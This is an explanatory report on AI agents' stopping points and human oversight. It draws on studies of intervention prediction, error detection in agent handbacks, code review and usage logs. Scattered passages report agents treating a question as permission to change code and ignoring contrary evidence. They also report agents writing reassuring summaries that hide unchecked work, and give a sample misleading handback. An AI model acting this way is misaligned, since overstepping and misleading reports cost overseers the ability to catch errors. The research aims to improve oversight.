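| Stop at every step | 37 | 214 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 0.15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 8 | 8 | 0.30 |

The timing score runs from 0 to 1. A model earns points for stopping at exactly the right step and loses points for earlier false alarms.

The trained model was right on 85.3% of steps, but a rule of never stopping would have been too, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points compares the trained models with untrained versions that did much worse than that rule. Training did help Gemma, which caught as many interventions as GPT-4o with less than a quarter of the false alarms, though it still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. All of these models are more than a year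 old, and newer ones may predict better.

Guo and colleagues also put a trained model into a working agent, which asked for help only when the model predicted that the person would step in. Across six questions, 16 people rated this agent an average of 36.8% higher than people had rated the original. But 12 of the 16 had never used the original, and the researchers did not assign people to the two agents at random. People may also have liked the new agent just because it asked less often. A better test would compare the new agent with one that asks equally often but at fixed intervals.

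Even a perfect prediction of when people step in won't always match when they should. If users overlook a wrong date, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to overlook it too. Such a model may help the agent avoid unwanted questions, but the checks before irreversible actions shouldn't depend on it.

People also differed in how they intervened. Some stepped in briefly and handed control back, some took over late and finished the job themselves, and others never intervened. An agent could use these habits to decide how often to ask each person, as long as it keeps the checks that protect against serious harm.

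### Waiting for an agent

While an agent works, the person must either wait or do something else. Zhou and colleagues found that current products left people in a passive "wait state" during a run. People can avoid this by turning to other work, but then each call from the agent makes them switch twice, first to recall the agent's job and then to return to their own.

The length of the wait therefore matters in an odd way. Suppose the manager waits if the agent will need less than a minute, and otherwise starts something else. Suppose also that recalling the agent's job takes one minute and getting back into other work takes two. These figures are invented and exclude the time spent answering.

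| Agent stops every | Manager's time lost per stop | Time lost per hour of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

A single stop after five minutes takes six times as much of the manager's time as one after 30 seconds, and it comes just when the manager has got into something else. A stop after an hour may be easier to fit in, because the manager has probably reached several task boundaries by then and the agent can interrupt at the next one. But a series of 30-second stops is the worst arrangement, because it keeps the manager at the screen for the whole job.

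An agent should therefore use the first half-minute, before the person turns to other work, to ask any questions it can foresee. In the shop, it could read a sample of the records, find the families who share an address, and ask about them straight away. After that, it should try to work for a long stretch. If it expects to need the manager again in 20 minutes, it should say so, so that the manager can choose work that fits. Estimates that are often wrong would be little help, because the manager would start checking early.

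### Several agents at once

Someone who runs several agents can answer one while the others work. Suppose each agent works for 15 minutes between questions, and each question takes three minutes of the person's time, including the time to switch tasks. If the questions arrived one after another without overlapping, one person could keep six agents busy but would have no time for anything else.

Real questions don't arrive in rotation. If the lengths of the work periods and of the answers vary at random, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives these averages:

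| | Three agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's time spent on questions | 47% | 81% |
| Time a question waits before the person turns to it | 1.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Questions answered per hour | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Length of each free period between questions | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Doubling the number of agents increases the work done by only about 70%, because agents spend more time waiting for answers. The short free periods are a bigger problem for anyone who has their own work to do. With three agents, the person is free for more than half the hour, but in periods that average only five minutes.

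The calculation also assumes that questions take no longer to answer when there are more agents. The memory account gives a reason to doubt this, because unfinished jobs compete for the person's attention. If one agent is merging customer records and another is merging supplier records, the manager could easily apply one job's rule to the other, so each question should at least name the job it belongs to.

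Answering questions in rounds gives the person longer free periods. With three agents and a round every half-hour, the manager would spend up to nine minutes on questions and then have at least 21 minutes without interruption. But the manager would answer at most six questions an hour instead of about nine, so the agents would get less done unless they had other work while they waited. Rounds are therefore worthwhile if the manager's own work needs concentration, but not if the manager is there mainly to keep the agents going.

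## Handing work back so that its errors can be found

Someone who returns to an agent at a good moment, with time to look, can still approve bad work if they can't tell from what they're shown that something is wrong. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people notice errors, one with a web search agent and one with a coding agent.

### Reading the record of an agent's steps

Most agents keep a record of their plan, actions and observations. In three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people can use such a record to find errors. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

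In the opening study, participants supervised several jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. In another job, the record listed three items added to a food order when only two had been added, and the participant believed the record.

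Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three kinds of summary, which they wrote by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited evidence for the answer, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the text and 15 with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half. Participants used each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

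People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. For example, looking up two prices and subtracting one from the other is a reasonable way to compare passes with tickets, but the answer can still be wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

The last study tested an interface that combined the full record with a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Participants judged four finished answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. The second row of the table follows from the published averages.

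| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy comes from just two judgments, and the agent's answer was right in both. People caught as many errors as before. They seem to have caught them faster, though with 12 participants that could be chance. They also became more confident, especially when they were wrong.

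The design may have encouraged this. The interface showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. However, they could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit for people who would not do that.

### When the tests pass

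In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before moving on.

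They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only about 0.2 points lower after a miss than after a fix.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
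| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. One function had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people caught that defect. In another function, which merged overlapping class times, the agent also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people caught the error.

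After three functions, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks no more often than before, but the checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. A third of all the functions had silent defects, and participants could see between rounds that they had missed some, so they were probably more alert than people are in daily work.

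### More to review, fewer errors found

The functions in that experiment were short. An agent that has worked for an hour may hand back hundreds of changed lines, and experiments on ordinary code review suggest that people find a smaller share of the errors in a larger change.

Baum and colleagues (2019) had 50 people, most of them professional developers, review a change of 31 lines and then two larger ones of 233 and 490 lines. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and about 35% in each of the large ones. Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared a single kind, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 found this defect in the small change. Only 19 found one of the two examples in a large change, and only 16 found the other.

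The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed. But reviewers found the swapped values about equally often whether the large change containing them came second or third, which suggests that tiredness was not the main cause. They also spent only three to seven seconds per line on the large changes, compared with 16 on the small one.

Dividing a change into parts doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more errors. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students about 100 lines of code to review, containing three planted defects. Half received two pieces of work mixed in a single change, and half received them separately. The groups found 20 and 17 defects out of 42 each, a difference that could easily be chance. Separating the work did reduce false alarms from six to one.

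Both groups had the same amount of code to read, and 100 lines may not have been enough to overload anyone. With only 28 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, an agent has to stop earlier or do less to give the reviewer less to read, because 500 lines delivered as ten changes at once are still 500 lines.

The order of files can also affect which errors a reviewer finds. In an experiment with 106 people, *First Come First Served* (2022) placed two defects in different files and varied which file came first. Position made no difference to whether reviewers found one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find a defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that these reviewers also spent less time on later files. Popular review tools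 sort files alphabetically, so an agent should point the reviewer to the riskiest file first.

### The limit of 200 to 400 lines

Programmers often hear that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The rule comes from a study at Cisco of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers, which ended in 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers reported far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear analysed the results, and its founder, Jason Cohen, confirmed in an interview with Dr. Dobb's that the study used the company's own reviewing software.

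The measure is a bigger problem than the commercial interest. The study counted the defects that reviewers logged, and nobody knew how many they had missed. Large changes may contain more moved or generated code, which could have fewer defects per line to find. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 per review, so some changes must have been very large.

A count of logged defects also mixes serious errors with minor ones. Mäntylä and Lassenius found in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* that 75% of the defects reviewers reported did not affect the software's visible behavior. Most of these concerned how easy the code was to understand or change.

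The rule has nevertheless become stricter over time. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching page, calls the limits "rigid" and supports them with a study in which 66% to 75% of detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. That figure covers only detected defects and may just reflect how much code arrives in changes of that size, so it can't show that reviewers miss more in larger changes.

Baum and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew where the defects were. It supports smaller handbacks but doesn't establish a maximum size, because it tested nothing between 31 and 233 lines.

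### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents usually hand work back as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. The most detailed record of what happens when agents write most pull requests comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

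| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with automatic review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

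After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Both medians are well below the supposed limit of 200, so a rule about the size of each handback would have done little for these reviewers, whose main problem was the number of handbacks.

After adjustment for author, month and size, developers merged AI-written pull requests about as often as others. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the extra time was spent waiting for reviewers rather than making more repairs.

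The number of reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose about 1.4-fold per developer, but reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests, which rose 1.8-fold. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and the researchers warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

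Datasets from public projects are much larger but harder to interpret. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests and cites a study in which maintainers rejected 46% of agents' proposed fixes. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites another sample in which maintainers merged 84% of agents' changes, more than half of those without modification. Size does seem to affect whether a change is merged, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent studied.

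Whether an agent's work is accepted depends heavily on which project receives it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among the projects most willing to merge, 97% of the merged fixes from OpenAI's Codex had no third-party review, so a high acceptance rate can reflect a lack of review.

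A quick merge is just as ambiguous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that public projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests.

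### What a handback should contain

A shorter handback gives the reviewer less to read, but they also need to know where to look for errors. The errors in the two experiments suggest what the handback should include.

| Part | What it should contain | What it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Changes and totals taken from the system itself | A record of three items when the basket gained two |
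| What it assumed | Each choice that could change the result | An estimated price that looks like a real one |
| What it did not check | Requirements without a test, and information it couldn't find | A test that never includes a refund |
| What nobody can undo | Messages, payments and the limits of any backup | An approval that comes too late |
| What would expose a failure | A case that comes out differently if the work is wrong | General checks that pass either way |

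The last part matters most, because its absence explains most of the misses in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, and they recognised the defect in 30 of them. People who design a test know what they are looking for, so someone who receives one from an agent may do worse, though neither experiment tested this.

An agent can help a person find its mistakes without having found them itself. It only has to identify its assumptions. For each important one, it can look for a case in which the most obvious alternative would give a different result, then show the person that case.

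The agent's reassurances can do harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts containing figures. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewers looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to open a handback with "everything works".

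Explanations may also narrow a reviewer's attention. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, who found hardly any defects in those changes. Perhaps the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or perhaps the reviewers checked only what the notes mentioned. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation. The second is a serious risk with an agent, because an agent can write a fluent note without rechecking anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a short summary can also hide the point where the decisive action occurred.

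### Two handbacks for the shop

Suppose the shop's agent has merged customer records in the live database, with the manager's approval, and stopped before sending the emails. A poor handback might read:

> I merged the duplicate customers and checked the results. The total number of orders is the same as before, and the email is ready to send. Shall I send it?

Every statement in it could be true even if the agent had merged a husband and wife. One person's orders would have moved to the other's record, so the total would still be right. A better version would be:

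> I merged 280 pairs of records and left 20 doubtful pairs alone. I have not sent any emails. Could you look at these six pairs first? I assumed that two records with the same email address and phone number belong to one customer, but in these six the first names differ. If any pair is two people, my rule is wrong. The database has 1,912 orders for these customers, the same as before the merge. I did not check whether each order is under the right person or whether discount codes moved across. I can restore the 9:00 backup, but that would erase the 14 orders that have come in since. Nobody can recall the emails after I send them. The draft and the list of 280 recipients are below.

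The better version is longer, but it gives the manager a specific job: checking the six pairs where the rule is most likely to fail. At ten seconds each, that takes about a minute. The manager also learns that restoring the backup becomes a worse option with every new order, which is a reason to check now.

Checking the six pairs would still miss some cases, such as a father and son who share a first name and an email address. The manager could add a few randomly chosen pairs to catch problems the agent didn't think of. The program, rather than the model, should supply the totals and the list of recipients, since the model's account may be wrong.

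### Can tests and automatic reviewers do the job?

Tests are fast, and a second model can read every line of even a long change. If these checks catch the errors, an agent could hand back one large finished change and spare the person several small reviews. The results of He et al. give this view some support, since human review became less common at the company without a rise in the share of reverts.

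This is right for errors that a test can detect, but silent defects pass the tests, and a pass can make people less likely to look further. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that when both the test cases and the compulsory check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Asking the agent to write more tests helps only if one of them covers the requirement it misread. If it misread the requirement as excluding refunds, its tests will probably ignore them too.

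A separate reviewer can catch some of these errors, particularly because agents often ignore contrary evidence in their own records, but the reviewer needs more than the agent's summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a checking model may share the agent's blind spots if it has the same information and the same goal. The paper also audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty of them clearly described the tools that agents used, but only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and only two a way to recover from a bad action. One person did most of the classification, and real systems may have controls that their documents don't mention.

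The same paper argues that less supervision during the work postpones the checking. Someone still has to find the errors that automatic checks miss, and by then they may have less power to prevent harm. A review before merging code is too late if the agent's test run has already called an outside service or revealed a password. If the shop relied on the order total, customers who received someone else's order history would be the first to discover a bad merge.

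Small handbacks are therefore most useful where tests can't judge the work or where the next step is hard to reverse. Elsewhere, an organisation can let agents hand back more at once if it has evidence that the automatic checks are good enough. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how many tasks to audit before skipping review, which is about three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. If that rate is 1%, the organisation needs to audit about 300 tasks of the same kind and find no errors.

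But the auditors must be able to find the errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of silent defects. If auditors catch the same share of errors, 300 clean audits are consistent with an error rate as high as about 2.6%, and supporting a limit of 1% would take about 770 clean audits.

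## Judging from usage records whether an assistant stops in the right places

Few teams can audit 770 finished jobs, but most already have logs of what their agents did. A log can show when a turn began, who ended it and what the person wrote next. It doesn't directly show whether the agent stopped at the right moment, and each of the usual measures can be interpreted in two opposite ways.

| Measure | What it counts | A high figure as good news | A high figure as bad news |
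|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from the person's message to the agent's next stop | The agent finishes bigger jobs alone | It keeps going after a mistake |
| User interrupts | Share of turns that the person cuts short | People are watching and step in when it matters | The agent carries on when it should have stopped |
| Clarifying questions | Share of turns in which the agent asks something | It notices what it doesn't know | It asks what it could have looked up |
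| Pushback | Share of turns followed by a correction, rejection or failure report | People get control back early enough to change course | The agent did the wrong work |
| Share of work kept | Share of the agent's output that stays in the product | The work was what people wanted | Nobody looked at it closely |

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported that in June 2026 about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59% of those from the longest. So about 22% of the shortest conversations and at least 47% of the longest ended in merged code. Returning control more often may help people get what they want, or people may drop jobs they don't much care about after one turn and keep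 talking when they need the result.

### What a log leaves out

Even the measured length of a turn depends on which waits the analyst counts. University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* times a request from the user's message to the agent's last output before the next message, which includes waits for tools but not the user's time to reply. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long OpenAI's Codex was active and included gaps of up to 30 minutes. They excluded longer gaps because the agent was often waiting for its user, but a 20-minute wait for the user's answer mid-turn could still count as work.

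Turn length also provides little information about someone who runs several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to an average of three agents running around the clock. Three very long turns could produce the same total as hundreds of short ones, but would make very different demands on the person.

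A log can also record the wrong reason for a turn ending. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple log could record such a turn as finishing normally.

A product's design sometimes determines what counts as an intervention. GitHub's cloud agent responds only to comments that tag it by name, so *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts those comments as interventions. That count misses developers who fix the agent's code themselves without tagging it.

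### Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and early January. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

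More experienced users turned on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

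The pattern also has less favorable explanations. Without approval prompts, users have to interrupt to stop actions they would have refused at the prompt, so some of the extra interrupts may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder work. And the approval figures include only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start.

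Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interrupts and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
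| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 14% of interrupts were not complaints, since those users either had what they needed or wanted to take over. Claude's stops to ask for access were probably unavoidable. Its most common reason for stopping, to offer a choice of approaches, is harder to judge, because some of those choices must have mattered to the user and Claude could have made others alone.

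### Stanford's open-source developers

The September 2026 revision of *SWE-chat*, from Stanford, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, who chose to publish their logs alongside their code. The table compares the two studies, using only the Claude Code sessions from *SWE-chat*.

| | Anthropic | *SWE-chat* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
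| 99.9th percentile | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns, rising to 9% with experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |
| Clarifying questions | More common than interrupts | About 3% of turns |

Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The definition of pushback includes messages in which users change their own minds, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so some of it doesn't reflect a mistake by the assistant. A small language model labeled which messages were pushback, and it agreed with people on 79% of test cases. If it was wrong equally often across the whole dataset, and all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

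A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the first release of *SWE-chat*. They counted an episode only when the conversation contained evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and they counted each episode once, however many messages it took to resolve. They found about 0.05 episodes per user turn in command-line tools, the kind *SWE-chat* covers, and 0.13 in code editors.

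Some of those episodes were about when the agent should stop. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them not to, and others treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Tang and colleagues couldn't see corrections that developers made without saying anything, so their count misses some failures.

### Work that people kept

In *SWE-chat*, 59% of the lines that agents wrote reached the committed code, which is the version saved to the project's history. People deleted most of the rest before committing. The figure was 44% in the April release, but by September the dataset had more than three times as many repositories and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions, so the increase doesn't show that any particular agent improved.

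Keeping more of an agent's work doesn't mean that the work is better. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. People kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Yet the commits written almost entirely by agents introduced more security flaws:

| Who wrote the committed code | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
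|---|---|
| The person | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

A team that judged its stopping points by the share of the assistant's work that people kept would have preferred the sessions with the most flaws. The difference in flaws may not come from how people supervised, though, because people probably leave different kinds of software to agents. An automatic scanner found the flaws, and a third of them were violations of a single rule about how projects refer to outside build tools.

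### Who stops the work more often?

Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found the opposite. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. *SWE-chat* counted uses of one tool that shows the user a question with a set of options. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and work out why it had stopped, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply could also count.

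Plans also make it harder to distinguish an agent's stop from a user's interruption. When Claude Code finishes a plan, it stops for approval, and a user who wants something different may interrupt there. Handing over a plan was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns in *SWE-chat*, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. If each of the 2,966 plans counts as a stop by the agent and interruptions at those points are excluded, agents stopped themselves in roughly 4.4% of turns and users interrupted in 3.8%. Without this adjustment, users interrupted more often than agents stopped themselves. The estimate is rough because the figures for plans cover all the agents in the dataset, while the other rates cover only Claude Code.

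The two studies also had different users, but this doesn't clearly explain the result. *SWE-chat*'s users are early adopters, who by Anthropic's account should interrupt more than average, but they interrupted less. One reason may be that the dataset omits sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent did. About 16% of its sessions also come from the company that makes the logging tool.

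Claude Code also changed between the studies. It asked for approval of each action by default during Anthropic's study, but by August automatic approval was the usual default. The rates in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly stable from January to September, though, so the studies' different dates probably matter less than their different definitions.

### Limits that developers set

In a coding tool, the user has a lot of control over how long the agent runs, but developers of other products often set a limit in advance. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents that were in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

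In interviews, developers gave several reasons for such limits, including the difficulty of the task, unpredictable planning and the time each run took. Most of the teams set the sequence of work in advance. The survey ended in October 2025 and relied partly on the researchers' professional networks, so it is weak evidence about what companies do now. Agents in *SWE-chat* averaged about nine actions per prompt, so a ten-step limit might not affect most turns.

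By August 2026, Anthropic had moved in the other direction. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic approval than under the previous default. That doesn't mean it does nine times as much work in a turn. Removing eight evenly spaced approval prompts from a job makes the unbroken stretch nine times longer, even though the agent does the same work.

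The customers' accounts in the article show more about where stops belong. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The same engineer checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto approves actions by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent message people without asking. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, but they all make the agent wait for a person where a mistake would affect other people or live systems.

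### Could agents safely run longer?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". It noted that the longest turns had grown steadily, without jumps when new models came out. If capability were the only limit, each new model should have produced a jump. The steady growth suggests that trust, habits or the product limited how long agents worked. But this evidence covers only the longest turn in a thousand, and those turns later became shorter.

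Usage records from Anthropic's staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. By that measure, intervening less didn't hurt their results. But better models would produce both changes, since people have less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes. The figures don't show what would have happened if staff had intervened less often with the same model.

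METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic also compared this estimate with the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, but warned that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent that does five hours' work in 20 minutes has no reason to run longer. The figure also refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, which is far too low for unsupervised work on a live database.

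A longer run is also more likely to include an irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so letting the assistant run longer for everyone would be harmless for some users and dangerous for others.

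### Is autonomy outpacing oversight?

The Stanford researchers argue that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users interrupted or pushed back on half of turns, while agents asked questions in only about 3%.

The gap between 3% and 50% doesn't by itself show that agents ask too little. The researchers would also need to know how many pushbacks a question could have prevented. Most turns are short, and many need no question. A question also can't prevent a bug that the agent doesn't know about, or reveal a better idea that the user hasn't had yet. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything as when they shared the work, so they were still supervising.

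The stronger reason for caution is that today's results depend on people watching. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of episodes only wasted effort or damaged trust, and just 11 of 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But among episodes whose resolution was shown in the conversation, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91% of cases and on its own initiative in 3%. Most conversations didn't show the outcome, so these shares are uncertain. Even so, serious damage might not stay as rare if people checked less often.

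Anthropic's claim is mainly about what models can do, and Stanford's is about how well people and agents catch mistakes, so both could be right. Finding out whether a particular agent should run longer requires an experiment that varies when the agent stops.

### Testing a change of stopping policy

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent should wait for a reply after stating its assumptions. It should test two versions of the agent that both list their assumptions before the first edit, one that then waits for a reply and one that continues working. The model, the approval settings and the wording should be the same in both, or the company won't know what caused any difference.

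Replaying old sessions is a cheap way to reject bad policies early. The company can't just send the recorded messages again, because a user who complained about an early commit has no reason to complain if the new version doesn't make one. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, instead use a recording to build a simulated user who knows what the real one wanted and responds to what the new agent does. They score each replay as follows:

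**score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)**

The message count leaves out the opening request. If the real user sent three further messages, an agent that meets 90% of the goals with five messages scores 60%, while one that meets 80% with two scores 107%. Because an answer to a useful question counts the same as a correction, this score favours agents that ask less. For a test of stopping points, it is better to report the share of goals met and the message count separately.

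The simulated users also make mistakes. In about a third of replays, they asked for something earlier than the real user had, and in about half they requested extra work. A simulated user has no other work to return to, so only a test with real people can measure how the stops affect the rest of their day.

In that test, each person should use both versions for several weeks, in random order. Developers differ so much in the autonomy they give agents that each person's results with one version should be compared with their own results with the other. The version should not change from task to task, because people who expect interruptions may work worse even when none comes.

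The company should mainly measure the person's total time per finished task, including repairs, and the errors found by a reviewer who doesn't know which version produced the work. It should also record any action the user didn't authorise and check how much of the work is still in place a month later.

Two further records would show whether individual stops were in the right place. Before each question, the agent can log what it would do without an answer. If the user's reply matches the logged plan, the stop changed nothing. Each time a user pushes back, a reviewer can judge whether an earlier question would have prevented it. These records give estimates of needless and missing stops, which the usual measures don't provide.

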